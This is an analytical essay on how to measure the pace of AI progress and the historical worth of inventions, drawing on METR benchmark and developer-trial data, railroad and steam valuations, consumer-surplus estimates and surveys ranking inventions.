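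Models have done poorly on some tasks that need judgment. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that no model in METR's original data succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the longer tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated benchmark horizons with records of AI use on real research inside OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times too long. The real horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

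Most of this evidence concerns the level of ability, not its rate of growth. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, though the levels of ability differed. Naam's comparison concerns the rate, but it covers four months at one company.

A pass mark can also make steady progress look like a leap. Suppose an AI does a job that takes 20 steps, and one mistake ruins it. If the chance of a mistake at each step falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the chance of finishing the job rises from 12% to 36% and then to 60%. Somebody who will use the AI only if it succeeds more than half the time sees no progress and then a breakthrough, though the error rate halved each time. A time horizon largely avoids this problem because it draws on tasks of many lengths. In this example, the longest job that the AI finishes half the time grows from about 7 steps to 14 and then 27, doubling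 each time.

### Developers who felt faster and were slower

People can misjudge speed even when they have just done the work themselves. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 real tasks from open-source software projects that they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

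Forgetting and misdating can't explain an error about work from the past few months, but salience might. Watching an AI write a page of code in seconds is striking, while the work of checking and correcting that page is spread over the afternoon and is less noticeable. The trial didn't establish that salience caused the error.

The slowdown is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report December - February* (2026) describes a follow-up suggesting that newer models speed developers up materially. But METR no longer considers the method reliable. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to help with, so the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggest. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define.

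Developers in the trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of 119/80, or about 1.5. This is a large error about AI's effect at one time, whereas ESPAI asks about change over time. If respondents to METR's later survey on the value of their work overestimated AI's effect by the same factor, their answers for March 2025 and March 2026 would fall from 1.3 and 2 times to about 0.9 and 1.3. They would have been wrong that AI helped them in 2025, but right that it was helping more a year later. This is only an illustration, because value and speed are different things and the two groups were different people. Still, METR's trial and follow-up also show a change from a loss to a gain.

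A researcher's own speedup is also a poor guide to how much faster the field is moving. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how the two differ at Anthropic. AI capability grows through better methods and more training compute. If AI doubles overall progress by improving only the methods, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12 times. They could be right about their own work while the company's progress only doubles, but a researcher who judged the field by that speedup would overestimate its pace about sixfold.

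Researchers who answer ESPAI have better evidence about their field than the developers had about their own speed. The developers never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. A researcher in speech recognition can compare published error rates from two different years, and the trial provides little evidence about judgments based on such comparisons.

### How much of the reported speed-up the measurements explain

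For the years before 2012, there is little perceived acceleration to explain. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, observe that people usually describe AI's history as a long preamble to a revolution that began around 2012. Training compute grew at a steady exponential rate for most of that earlier period, and the few people Hanson asked in 2012 reported no acceleration.

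Between 2012 and 2022, the measurements support the majority's answer only if "faster" means more progress per year in absolute terms. The median respondent to the 2016 ESPAI had started work in about 2010, so both halves of that career fell in the period when compute doubled every six months. Compute doubled about six times in each half, and was about 64 times as high at the end of the second half as at the end of the first. METR's time horizons have roughly followed a single exponential trend since 2019. No comparable measure of capability covers 2012 to 2018, so capability may have started doubling faster in those years without either index showing it.

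Epoch AI found an acceleration that shows up even on a logarithmic scale, but it began in April 2024, six months after the 2023 ESPAI, so it can't be the acceleration that 60% of the survey's respondents reported. They were either counting absolute gains, describing their own subfields, or mistaken.

Researchers who answer today have stronger grounds for reporting a speed-up. A five-year career that began in December 2021 has its midpoint in June 2024, close to the break. Measured by ECI, progress in the second half would be nearly twice as fast as in the first, though the true difference is probably smaller in areas where a program can't check the answers. Respondents who count in doublings would once have answered "about the same", but now have reason to choose the second half. If researchers follow the evidence, the share who report a speed-up should rise above its 2023 level, most of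 all among those who work on programming and mathematics.

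## How economic historians measure what an invention was worth

Benchmark scores show how fast AI systems are improving, but they don't help an expert judge whether AI will matter as much as electricity or the railways. That comparison requires some idea of what the older inventions were worth. The economic historian Robert Fogel showed in 1962 why an invention's worth can't be judged by how common it became. As Leunig explains in *Social savings* (2010), if railroads had been only slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise identical, they would have taken over the canals' traffic but made the country hardly any richer.

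An invention's worth depends on what people would have done without it. Economists estimate that worth in several ways, which can give very different figures for the same invention.

### Social saving

Fogel's measure was social saving, the extra cost society would have borne in a year had it used the next best alternative:

social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity used with the invention

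Historians usually express the result as a share of national income. They rarely know the true costs, so they use prices instead, which assumes that competition kept the two close together.

Suppose railroads carry 100 units of freight a year at $1 each, canals would charge $1.50, and national income is $1,000. The social saving is $0.50 × 100 = $50, or 5% of national income.

This calculation assumes that shippers would have sent all 100 units by canal. If they would have sent only 60 at the higher price, the other 40 were not worth $1.50 to them, and the railroad's gain on those units is less than 50 cents each. Consumer surplus, which is what users would have paid for a good minus what they did pay, allows for this. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the average gain on the 40 extra units is half the price difference:

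gain = ($0.50 × 60) + (½ × $0.50 × 40) = $40

The true gain is therefore 4% of national income. The more an invention cuts a price, the more social saving tends to overstate the gain. Leunig calculates that, for a good on which people spend the same total whatever its price, the gain in consumer surplus is 95% of the social saving when the price falls by 10%, but 26% when it falls to a tenth. Leunig's *Time is money* (2006) puts the social saving from passenger railways in England and Wales at 14% of national income in 1912, mostly because trains saved people time, and the consumer surplus at 6%.

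Fogel's estimate of what railroads were worth to the United States in 1890 depended heavily on the alternative he compared them with. If wagons had been the only other way to move goods, the social saving would have exceeded a third of national income. With canals available, the saving on farm produce shipped between regions was only about 1%. Fogel then added shorter journeys and used detailed maps to plan 37 more canals that engineers could have built, with a total length of 5,000 miles. He extended the results rather crudely to other freight, left out passengers, and concluded that railroads had saved at most 4.7% of the country's output. His method exaggerated railroads' value to shippers, but that didn't matter because he wanted to show that they were not indispensable.

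About 85% of Fogel's largest estimate came from railroads replacing wagons. The economist Albert Fishlow found that the trunk lines accounted for only 8% of the social saving, although they carried a large share of the traffic. Most of them followed routes that already had good canals, so the busiest lines were a poor guide to where railroads saved the most.

The main weakness of social saving is that it covers only the direct users of an invention. The economic historian Paul David objected in 1969 that cheaper transport might allow other industries to grow and cut their own costs, and suggested that the full benefit could be ten times Fogel's figure. David gave no examples of such industries, but Leunig gives one, the mail-order company Sears, whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages and offered perhaps 40,000 products. A business of that size needed fast, reliable delivery across the country,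 which canals could not have provided.

### Why the railroad estimates grew

Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck returned to Fogel's question in 2016 with a measure of how well each county could trade with every other:

market access of a county = sum over all other counties of (population × trade cost^−θ)

The trade cost is a multiplier, so 1.2 means that shipping adds 20% to the price of goods. θ describes how strongly such costs discourage trade. If θ is 8, for example, a city of 100,000 people adds about 23,000 to a county's market access when shipping there adds 20% to the price, and about 47,000 when it adds 10%. A railroad that halves this shipping cost in effect doubles the size of that market. A new line also changes market access for counties hundreds of miles away, which a count of local traffic would miss.

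Donaldson and Hornbeck compared market access with the price of farmland and estimated that removing the railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by about 60%. That loss equals about 3.2% of national output a year, close to a lower estimate by Fogel of 2.7%, which allows for farmers abandoning remote land.

In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) added manufacturing and obtained much larger figures. Using census records, they found that factories spent only about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of revenue. They take this as a sign that the factories were too small, either because owners charged high markups or because they couldn't borrow enough to expand. The extra production that railroads encouraged was therefore worth more than it cost.

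Suppose a county's factories spend $80 to make goods worth $100, leaving a surplus of $20. If a railroad lets them grow by a fifth without becoming more efficient, they spend $96, sell $120 of goods and have a surplus of $24. Fogel would have counted the cheaper freight but not the additional $4. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing* (2020), a brief on an earlier version of the study, distinguishes ratio productivity from aggregate productivity. In this example, the ratio of revenue to spending stays at 1.25 while the total surplus rises.

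Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that losing the railroads would have cost 5.5% of national output through this channel, with the American population held at its actual size. They add Fogel's 2.7% for more expensive transport, for a total of 8.2%, about three times his figure. The loss rises to 27% in another case they consider, where fewer people would have lived in the United States because many workers were immigrants who could have gone elsewhere. The model keeps each worker as well off as before in that case, so the 27% reflects a smaller national economy rather than a lower standard of living for the average worker.

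Hornbeck's *Amplified Gains from Transportation* (2025) puts the loss at 24% if Fogel's proposed canals had replaced the railroads, so the canals would have made up for only about a ninth of the 27% loss. Investors' profits would also have been a poor guide to the railroads' value. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that railroad capital earned society 48% a year, of which the railroads captured only 7%.

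These larger estimates depend on the 20-cent gap between spending and revenue. If part of that gap was a cost that census takers failed to record, the additional gain is smaller. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's argument still undermines Fogel's reasoning, because a social saving is not a safe upper limit if other industries are producing too little.

### Growth accounting

Growth accounting divides a country's productivity growth among its sources. An invention can contribute because firms buy more equipment that uses it, or because the industry that supplies it becomes more efficient:

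contribution = (income share of the invention's capital × growth of that capital per worker) + (output share of the invention's industry × productivity growth in that industry)

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) applied this method to steam power in Britain. Between 1850 and 1870, railway capital earned 2.1% of national income and grew by 5.9% a year per worker, so it contributed 0.12 percentage points to annual growth. Railways produced 4.0% of output and their productivity grew by 3.5% a year, which contributed another 0.14 points. Stationary steam engines added 0.12 points, bringing steam's total contribution to 0.38 points a year, its highest in any period.

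James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, about 80 years before the peak. Steam spread slowly because it was expensive. A unit of steam power in a Lancashire textile mill cost as much in 1830 as in 1800, and the price fell far only after the 1840s, when better boilers made high pressure economical. In 1830 British steam engines still produced no more power than water wheels and made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Even very rapid growth in such a small part of the economy could add little to the total.

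Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, compare steam with electricity and information technology. The table gives their estimates of how many percentage points each added to the annual growth of output per worker.

| Technology | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 0.01 (1760–1830) | 0.30 (1830–1870) | 0.31 (1870–1910) |
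| Electricity, United States | 0.10 (1899–1919) | 0.14 or 0.37 (1919–1929) | 0.20 (1929–1941) |
| Information technology, United States | 0.77 (1974–1995) | 1.50 (1995–2004) | 0.64 (2004–2012) |

With the longer periods and later estimates, steam's contribution shows a plateau rather than a peak. The higher figure for electricity in the 1920s includes the estimated gain from redesigning factories around electric motors, which made single-storey plants and better layouts practical. Crafts puts electricity's major boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations.

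Because of these delays, judging a technology by its early years can be misleading. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts and Woltjer find it odd that this puzzled anyone, because the contribution of computers was already stunning by the standards of steam and electricity. The IMF (2025) gives reorganisation as one reason for such delays, since steam required owners to move workers into factories and electrification required them to rebuild production lines.

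Crafts and Woltjer call information technology a notable exception to the long delay. That is true of its first large contribution, but less so of its peak. Its strongest period began in 1995, 36 years after the microchip appeared in 1959. That gap is not much shorter than electricity's.

Compounding each row over its full period gives a rough total. Steam raised British output per worker by about 28% between 1830 and 1910, and information technology raised American output per worker by about 41% between 1974 and 2012. The figure for electricity between 1899 and 1941 is only 6–8%, although this excludes electricity's later contributions.

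Crafts is clear that growth accounting can't measure how much poorer each country would have been without the technology. The method can overstate the loss because it gives steam full credit for its capital, although without steam engines British investors would have put some of that money into water wheels and canals. It also usually omits gains that other industries made by using the technology in new ways, which makes the loss look smaller.

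Statisticians also measured the three technologies differently. Government statisticians adjust American computer prices for improvements in quality, but nobody has adjusted steam engine prices as thoroughly. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds almost 0.2 percentage points a year to the figure for information technology, which is only part of its lead. Crafts and Woltjer doubt that better price data for electric motors would bring the figure for electricity close to the one for computers.

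An invention may also help people invent other things. In *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021), Crafts describes the essence of the first industrial revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run without producing rapid growth at the time. Growth accounting credits the resulting gains to the later inventions, so it would understate the value of any technology, possibly including AI, that was useful mainly for research.

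### The price of light

All of these estimates rely on price records, and price records can go badly wrong when one product replaces another. William Nordhaus, an economist, chose lighting to find out how badly in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994). Lamps have changed beyond recognition, but the light they give is the same thing it always was, so he could compare the price of light itself across thousands of years. He also expressed it in working time:

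labour price of light = cost of producing a fixed amount of light / hourly wage

His unit was 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly the light of one candle burning for 80 hours. By his estimates, a Babylonian worker in about 1750 BC had to work for more than 40 hours to buy that much light from an oil lamp. In 1800 it took about 5.4 hours of work, and in 1992, with a compact fluorescent bulb, it took less than half a second, a drop by a factor of about 45,000. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) reproduces the series, which goes back to wood fires in 100,000 BC.

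Ordinary price indexes missed most of this fall. Nordhaus found that they had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800. That is an average error of nearly 4% a year.

Errors of this kind can arise even when statisticians record every price correctly. Suppose candles cost $1 for an evening's light, and a new oil lamp gives the same light for 20 cents. Statisticians compare this year's candle prices with last year's and find no change. The next year, when most people have switched to lamps, they compare lamp prices with the previous year's and again find no change. The index stays flat although light costs a fifth of what it did, because the statisticians never compared the price of light from candles with the price of light from lamps.

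If similar errors affect many goods, official statistics understate how much inventions have raised living standards, and so do historians who rely on them. But lighting may be an extreme case, since few services have fallen in price as much.

A fall in price is also not the same as a gain in welfare. Suppose a household always spends 1% of its income on light and buys more as the price falls. The 45,000-fold fall since 1800 is then worth

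1 − 45,000^(−0.01) ≈ 10% of its income

This is a large gain for something the household spends so little on, but it is far smaller than one would guess from "45,000 times cheaper". Each additional unit of light is worth less than the one before, and most people have no use for 45,000 times as much.

### What people would pay for computers and electricity

Estimates of consumer surplus measure the gain in welfare directly. In *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers*, Greenwood and Kopecky (2007) modelled a typical American household that divides its spending between computers and everything else. Adjusted for quality, computer prices fell by about 25% a year after the Apple II appeared in 1977, and by 2004 computers, software and related equipment accounted for 0.6% of consumer spending. They fitted the model to these prices and purchases, then calculated how much income the household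 would give up rather than live without personal computers. They put the gain at 2–3% of consumer spending, several times what people spent on the machines.

The answer is sensitive to the details of the model. In an earlier revision of the same paper, Greenwood and Kopecky gave a range of 2–14%. A column on VoxEU compares a 4% estimate from their method with one from a simpler formula by the economist Jerry Hausman, who assumes that demand follows a straight line:

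gain ≈ ½ × share of spending / price elasticity

The price elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Hausman's formula puts the gain from personal computers at 0.16% of spending, which is 80 times his estimate for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal launched in 1989. This estimate for computers seems too low for one of the major inventions of the century.

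For electricity, the disagreement is far greater. It accounted for 1.5% of American consumer spending in 2001, and with an elasticity of 0.39 the formula gives

½ × 1.5% / 0.39 ≈ 1.9%

Greenwood and Kopecky's method gives 92%. A straight demand line implies that nobody would pay an enormous price for even a little electricity, but a family with no other source of power might pay a great deal to run one light and a refrigerator. Almost all of the difference comes from these first few units. Hardly any modern household has had to pay that much for electricity, so economists lack purchase data and have to assume the shape of demand in the range that matters most. This is the main weakness of consumer-surplus estimates for major inventions.

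The two measures rank electricity and computers in opposite orders. In growth accounting, information technology contributed far more than electricity, but by Greenwood and Kopecky's measure electricity was worth at least thirty times as much as personal computers. The comparison is loose, because information technology includes software and communications equipment that firms use, while the consumer estimates cover only households. Still, an expert could rank either one far above the other without being biased. We can test whether a ranking is distorted only after stating how we measure an invention's size.

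Search engines and email are free to use, so economists can't estimate demand for them from spending. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers instead ran experiments, published in 2019, in which they offered people a choice between keeping a service and giving it up for a stated sum. They varied the sum from person to person to find the amount that half of people would accept.

For Facebook, the researchers put the choices of a few randomly selected participants into effect, so those people lost access and received the money. They used hypothetical choices for broader categories such as search engines, because it would be hard to check that anyone had really given them up. In 2017 the median American wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $3,648 to go without digital maps. Together, these amounts nearly equaled the median annual income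 of an American adult, which was about $32,000.

Adding them up in this way would be a mistake, because each answer is the value of one service to someone who keeps all the others. Someone who loses search engines, for example, can still email a friend for the answer. A person who gives up email also still lives among people who expect everyone to have it. If nobody had email, offices would use telephones, faxes and letters, as they did until the 1990s. The figures therefore measure how much people depend on a service now, which may be far more than society gained from its invention.

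### Why losing something costs more than buying it

The choice experiments also measure how much money people would accept to give up a service, whereas Greenwood and Kopecky's 92% is the most a household would pay to keep electricity. The two amounts should be almost the same for small things, but they can differ greatly for a major invention.

The most a household can pay is everything it has, while there is no such limit on what it can demand. A simple model shows how this affects the result. Suppose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so that doubling income always brings the same improvement, and having the invention adds a fixed amount on top. If a household would pay at most a share w of its income to keep the invention, the compensation it would need for losing it, also as a share of income, is

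compensation = w / (1 − w)

| Most the household would pay | Least it would accept |
|---|---|
| 2.5% of income | 2.6% of income |
| 50% | 100% |
| 92% | 1,150% |

The compensation and the payment are nearly equal for an invention like the personal computer. For one on the scale of electricity, the compensation is more than twelve times the payment, even though the household values the invention the same way under both measures.

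The gap can even be infinite. If satisfaction from other goods levels off as income rises, no amount of extra money may make up for the loss. A billionaire without electricity could buy any number of candles and horses but still couldn't watch a film or get an X-ray. In Greenwood and Kopecky's model, households would give up 92% of their consumption to keep electricity, and no sum would compensate them for losing it.

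A psychological effect widens the gap further. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had just received a coffee mug demanded roughly twice as much to give it up as other students would pay for one. A mug is too cheap for income to explain the difference, so the students seem to have disliked losing something more than they liked gaining it. The same reluctance may raise the price people demand to give up search engines.

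Either question can be the right one, but mixing them makes recent inventions look too important. If one person values search engines by the compensation users demand to give them up, and another values the telegraph by what senders paid, the difference in method alone favours search engines.

### Lives saved

None of these methods is good at valuing an invention that keeps people alive. For medicine and public health, economists usually multiply the number of deaths prevented by a value per life:

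benefit = deaths prevented × value of a statistical life

The second term comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million.

The economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated in 2006 that Americans' gains in life expectancy since 1900 were worth over $1.2 million to the average person alive in 2000. National income statistics leave out almost all of this value, so ranking inventions by their contribution to growth would put vaccines and sewers much too low.

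It is hard to count the deaths that an invention prevented because other things were improving at the same time. In 2005 David Cutler and Grant Miller compared American cities that began to filter and chlorinate their water at different dates. They concluded that clean water caused nearly half of the fall in the death rate in major cities in the early twentieth century, and that its benefits were 23 times its costs. The study became a standard example of how much public health measures can achieve.

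Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later re-examined the question with data from 25 cities and found errors in the original figures. In their analysis, filtration reduced infant deaths by a little over a tenth, but neither it nor any other measure they studied contributed much to the fall in total mortality. The benefit is proportional to the number of deaths prevented, so if clean water saved only a fifth as many lives as Cutler and Miller thought, their ratio of 23 to 1 would fall below 5 to 1, which would still be an excellent return.

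Estimates for recent inventions can be just as uncertain. In 2022 researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million allowing for unreported COVID-19 deaths. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues put the figure at only about 2.5 million over a longer period, up to 2024. The two groups made different assumptions about how many people would have caught the disease without vaccines and how likely it was to kill them. The better records of recent years don't settle the matter, because nobody can observe how the pandemic would have gone without vaccines.

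The value assigned to a life is also uncertain. People pay more for safety as they grow richer, so applying a modern value to deaths in 1910 gives a much larger benefit than people at the time would have recognised. The result also depends on whether economists count lives or years of life. Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that Covid-19 vaccines saved about 15 million years of life, or roughly six for each death prevented, because most of those saved were old. A vaccine that prevents the same number of deaths among infants saves ten times as many years.

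### Which results can be compared

Economists used the same growth-accounting formula for steam, electricity and information technology, so the three sets of figures can be compared with some caution. Most of the other results in this table are not comparable, even when they are all percentages.

| Invention | Method | Result | Limits on comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| American railroads, 1890 | Social saving | At most 4.7% of national output | Covers freight only and ignores gains in other industries |
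| American railroads, 1890 | Market access | 3.2%, 8.2% or 27% of national output | The first figure covers farmland, the second adds manufacturing, and the third also lets the population shrink |
| British passenger railways, 1912 | Social saving and consumer surplus | 14% and 6% of national income | Both describe the same railways, and much of the gain is time that national income doesn't record |
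| Steam, Britain, 1850–1870 | Growth accounting | 0.38 percentage points a year | A yearly addition to growth, which builds up over time, so it can't be set against a one-year saving |
| Information technology, United States, 1995–2004 | Growth accounting | 1.50 percentage points a year | Comparable with steam only roughly, because statisticians adjusted computer prices more fully for quality |
| Light since about 1800 | Price per unit of service | Price indexes wrong by a factor of 900 to 1,600 | An error in measured prices, which is not a gain in income |
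| Personal computers, 2004 | Consumer surplus | 2–3% of consumer spending | Households only, and other models give anything from 0.16% to 14% |
| Electricity | Consumer surplus | 92% of consumer spending | Comparable with the 2–3% for computers, but a straight demand line gives 1.9% |
| Search engines, 2017 | Choice experiment | $17,530 a year for the median user | What people would accept, which can far exceed what they would pay |
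| Clean water in American cities | Value of lives saved | Benefits 23 times costs, before later corrections | A ratio to cost, so a cheap invention can score higher than a more important one |

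## Ranking AI against electricity and the internet

Economists rank electricity and computers in different orders depending on their method, so experts have no agreed figure for comparing AI with electricity. Most people rely on a general impression, and several writers have argued that such impressions favour whatever is newest. *Experiencing Change*, in UXPA Magazine, argues that people underestimate old changes because those changes are harder to recall.

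### Washing machines, toilets and horses

The economist Ha-Joon Chang claimed in *23 Things They Don't Tell You About Capitalism* (2010) that the washing machine changed the world more than the internet. In an interview in the NZ Herald, he said that people tend to "downplay things that happened a while ago". He argued that washing machines, piped water and electric irons freed women from housework. Women could then take paid jobs, which gave them more power at home, and domestic service largely died out. He thought the internet had mainly affected leisure.

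Chang also compared the internet with the telegraph. A message took two to three weeks to cross the Atlantic by ship and 20 to 30 minutes by telegraph. The internet cut the time to send a few pages from 30 seconds by fax to about 2 seconds. Chang put the telegraph's gain at 2,000 to 3,000 times, but his figures work out to roughly 700 to 1,500, still far more than the internet's 15. Speed is only part of what the internet offers, though. The Adam Smith Institute's reply to his book, in *23 Things We're Telling You About Capitalism IV*, points out that one email can reach 5,000 people. The institute, a free-market think tank, nevertheless accepts Chang's main claim, "so far at least", provided that the washing machine stands for household technology in general.

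Evidence on housework is mixed. Figures quoted in The Correspondent support Chang. They show that the average American household spent 58 hours a week on meals, laundry and cleaning in 1900 and 18 in 1975. But the economist Valerie Ramey used time diaries to estimate in 2009 that women of prime working age spent only about six hours a week less on work in the home in 1965 than in 1900. One likely reason is that families with washing machines washed their clothes more often. Chang argues that people underrate old inventions, but he may have overrated the washing machine.

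Robert Gordon, also an economist, made a similar case in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) by offering a choice. Under option A, you keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a laptop with internet access, but nothing invented since. Under option B, you get everything up to Facebook, Twitter and the iPad, but you have to carry your water in and your waste out. Gordon reports that his audiences usually laughed because option A was so obviously better.

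The choice is weaker evidence about the internet's value than people often suppose, because both options include the internet. Gordon was comparing all indoor plumbing with ten years of improvements to electronics. Gwern's *Plumbing vs Internet, Revisited* discusses the harder choice between plumbing and the internet itself. Gwern recalls preferring plumbing in 2000, being unsure by 2005, and having no doubt by 2010 that he would keep the internet. By then, shops, schools and employers assumed that everyone was online. His change of mind may therefore reflect a real increase in the internet's usefulness, though some of that increase is dependence, which also makes email hard to give up.

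Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, replied to Gordon on his blog, The Technium. Gwern quotes his description of farmers in Yunnan, China, who had mobile phones and social media accounts but no running water or toilets. Kelly argued that they could have afforded at least an outhouse, so they must have valued connection more. But their purchases are weak evidence of what each invention is worth to society, because a family can buy a phone by itself, while running water requires pipes that a whole village shares. Sanitation also protects the neighbours from disease, so a household has too little reason to pay for it.

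American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year between 1891 and 1972, which Gordon credits mainly to electricity, the internal combustion engine, plumbing and other inventions of the late nineteenth century. Growth then fell to 1.4%, recovered to 2.5% between 1996 and 2004 as firms adopted the internet, and dropped back to 1.3%. By his calculation, the revival left output per hour in 2012 about 9% higher than the slower trend would have, whereas growth at the postwar pace would have left it about two thirds higher. This comparison favours the older inventions because Gordon credits the whole group with their era's growth. Growth accounting estimates each technology's contribution separately, and by that method information technology added more than electricity.

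The historian David Edgerton argued more broadly in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories of technology tend to follow the dates of inventions and so overlook what most people were using at the time. The German army of the Second World War relied heavily on horses, for example, while the far more famous V-2 rocket did little for the war effort. Edgerton proposed judging technologies by how people used them. He also recognised, as Fogel had, that wide use doesn't prove importance, because people might have managed nearly as well with something else.

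### Do people who rank inventions favour recent ones?

Chang, Gordon and Edgerton each give examples, but if a bias towards recent inventions is common, it should also appear when people rank inventions. In December 1999, near the peak of the internet stock boom, a committee of the US National Academy of Engineering ranked the century's twenty greatest engineering achievements. It chose from 105 nominations by professional societies, judging them mainly by how much they had contributed to the quality of life over the past hundred years. The top five were, in order, electrification, the automobile, the airplane, water supply and electronics (National Academy of Engineering, 2009). Computers came 8th. The internet came 13th, behind air conditioning and highways. According to the National Academies' *The Past Half Century of Engineering* (2015), four of the top five were already well under way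 in 1914.

By a strict reading of its criterion, the committee arguably ranked the internet too high, although these engineers seem at first to have resisted the excitement of 1999. Most households didn't have the internet until the last few years of the century, so it had had little time to improve anyone's life. Household appliances, which had been saving work for decades, came 15th. Their low rank is only weak support for Chang's view, though, because electrification, water supply and refrigeration have separate entries and share the credit for easier housework.

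The list was also partly promotional. Physics Today's *Engineers Proclaim Top Achievements of 20th Century* quotes the academy's statement that the project was part of an effort to show the public the "importance and excitement of engineering".

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers asked its members a different question, about the century's greatest engineering feats. The Apollo space programme came first among 1,400 responses, according to Scientific American's *Mechanical Wonders of the Modern World* (2000), while spacecraft came only 12th on the academy's list. The moon landing was over thirty years old by then, so recency doesn't explain its ranking, but it was very vivid. It may also deserve first place as a feat, whatever its effect on daily life.

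Older inventions also did well in two other rankings. Ten of the twelve people who submitted rankings for The Atlantic's *The 50 Greatest Breakthroughs Since the Wheel* put the printing press at or near the top. In a 2007 poll described by The Correspondent, readers of the *British Medical Journal* chose sanitation as the greatest medical advance. The highest-ranked advance from the second half of the twentieth century, DNA, came fifth.

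Recent inventions do better when people have to think of the candidates themselves. The online magazine Edge asked prominent thinkers to name the most important invention of the past two thousand years. One of them, an editor at The New Yorker, noticed that most of the answers he had seen were inventions from about the last hundred years. He quoted another contributor, Philip Anderson, who wondered why nobody had yet mentioned the printing press. Some contributors may have avoided it because it was too obvious, but the pattern resembles the surveys in which students asked to list events from world history mostly named those of the past century. When people are given a list of both old and new inventions, their answers depend less on which ones come to mind.

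The wording of a ranking still matters. Writing About Our Generation's *100 Most Iconic Technologies* discusses a list that placed the iPhone 3rd, YouTube 8th and the combustion engine 24th. A technology is iconic if people recognise it, so ranking the iPhone that high isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Scientists compare Nobel Prizes

Patrick Collison, an entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist, used a method that depends even less on recall. In 2018 they asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries in their own fields and pick the more important. A physicist might have to choose between the Compton effect, which won in 1927, and giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007. Ninety-three physicists took part. Collison and Nielsen, quoted in UnHerd, likened the survey to a round-robin tournament. For each decade, they calculated the chance that a discovery from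 that decade would beat one from another.

The results differ by field, according to Clancy's summary in *Science is getting harder*. Physicists preferred discoveries from the 1910s to 1930s, when quantum mechanics was developed, and rated later decades lower. Chemists and life scientists preferred the second half of the twentieth century to the first, but showed no clear trend within it. None of the three groups consistently rated newer work higher.

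This is good evidence against a general tendency to overrate whatever is newer, but it doesn't cover the very recent past. Collison and Nielsen stopped at the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). The newest work in the comparison was therefore almost thirty years old. AI researchers are judging advances from the past few years, which have had much less time to fade from the news.

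The physicists may also have been right. Nobody has an independent measure of a discovery's importance, so their preference could reflect either the importance of quantum mechanics or the space that textbooks give it. Clancy adds that the number of scientists and papers grew greatly between 1950 and 1980. With more work to choose from, the winners should have been more impressive, yet the ratings in chemistry and medicine stayed roughly level.

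### Benefits that arrive late

A preference for older inventions isn't necessarily correct, because new ones may not have had time to show their worth. The economic historian Paul David made this argument about computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by comparing them with electricity. By 1899, nearly two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Electrification took roughly another twenty years to reach the halfway mark.

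David attributed the delay partly to factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work. Tearing down a sound building to do this made no sense, so many owners waited until the old one wore out.

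Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson made a related argument in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When firms adopt a major technology, they spend heavily on retraining, new procedures and redesigned products. Statisticians count the cost of this work but mostly miss its value.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year. The firm then assigns 10 of them to redesign its work around a new technology, and output drops to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the 10 employees are creating something valuable. A few years later, they return to production, and the 100 employees make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28% (115/90), but it is only 15% above its starting point, and part of that gain is a return on the earlier investment. On a graph, measured productivity first dips below its true path and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

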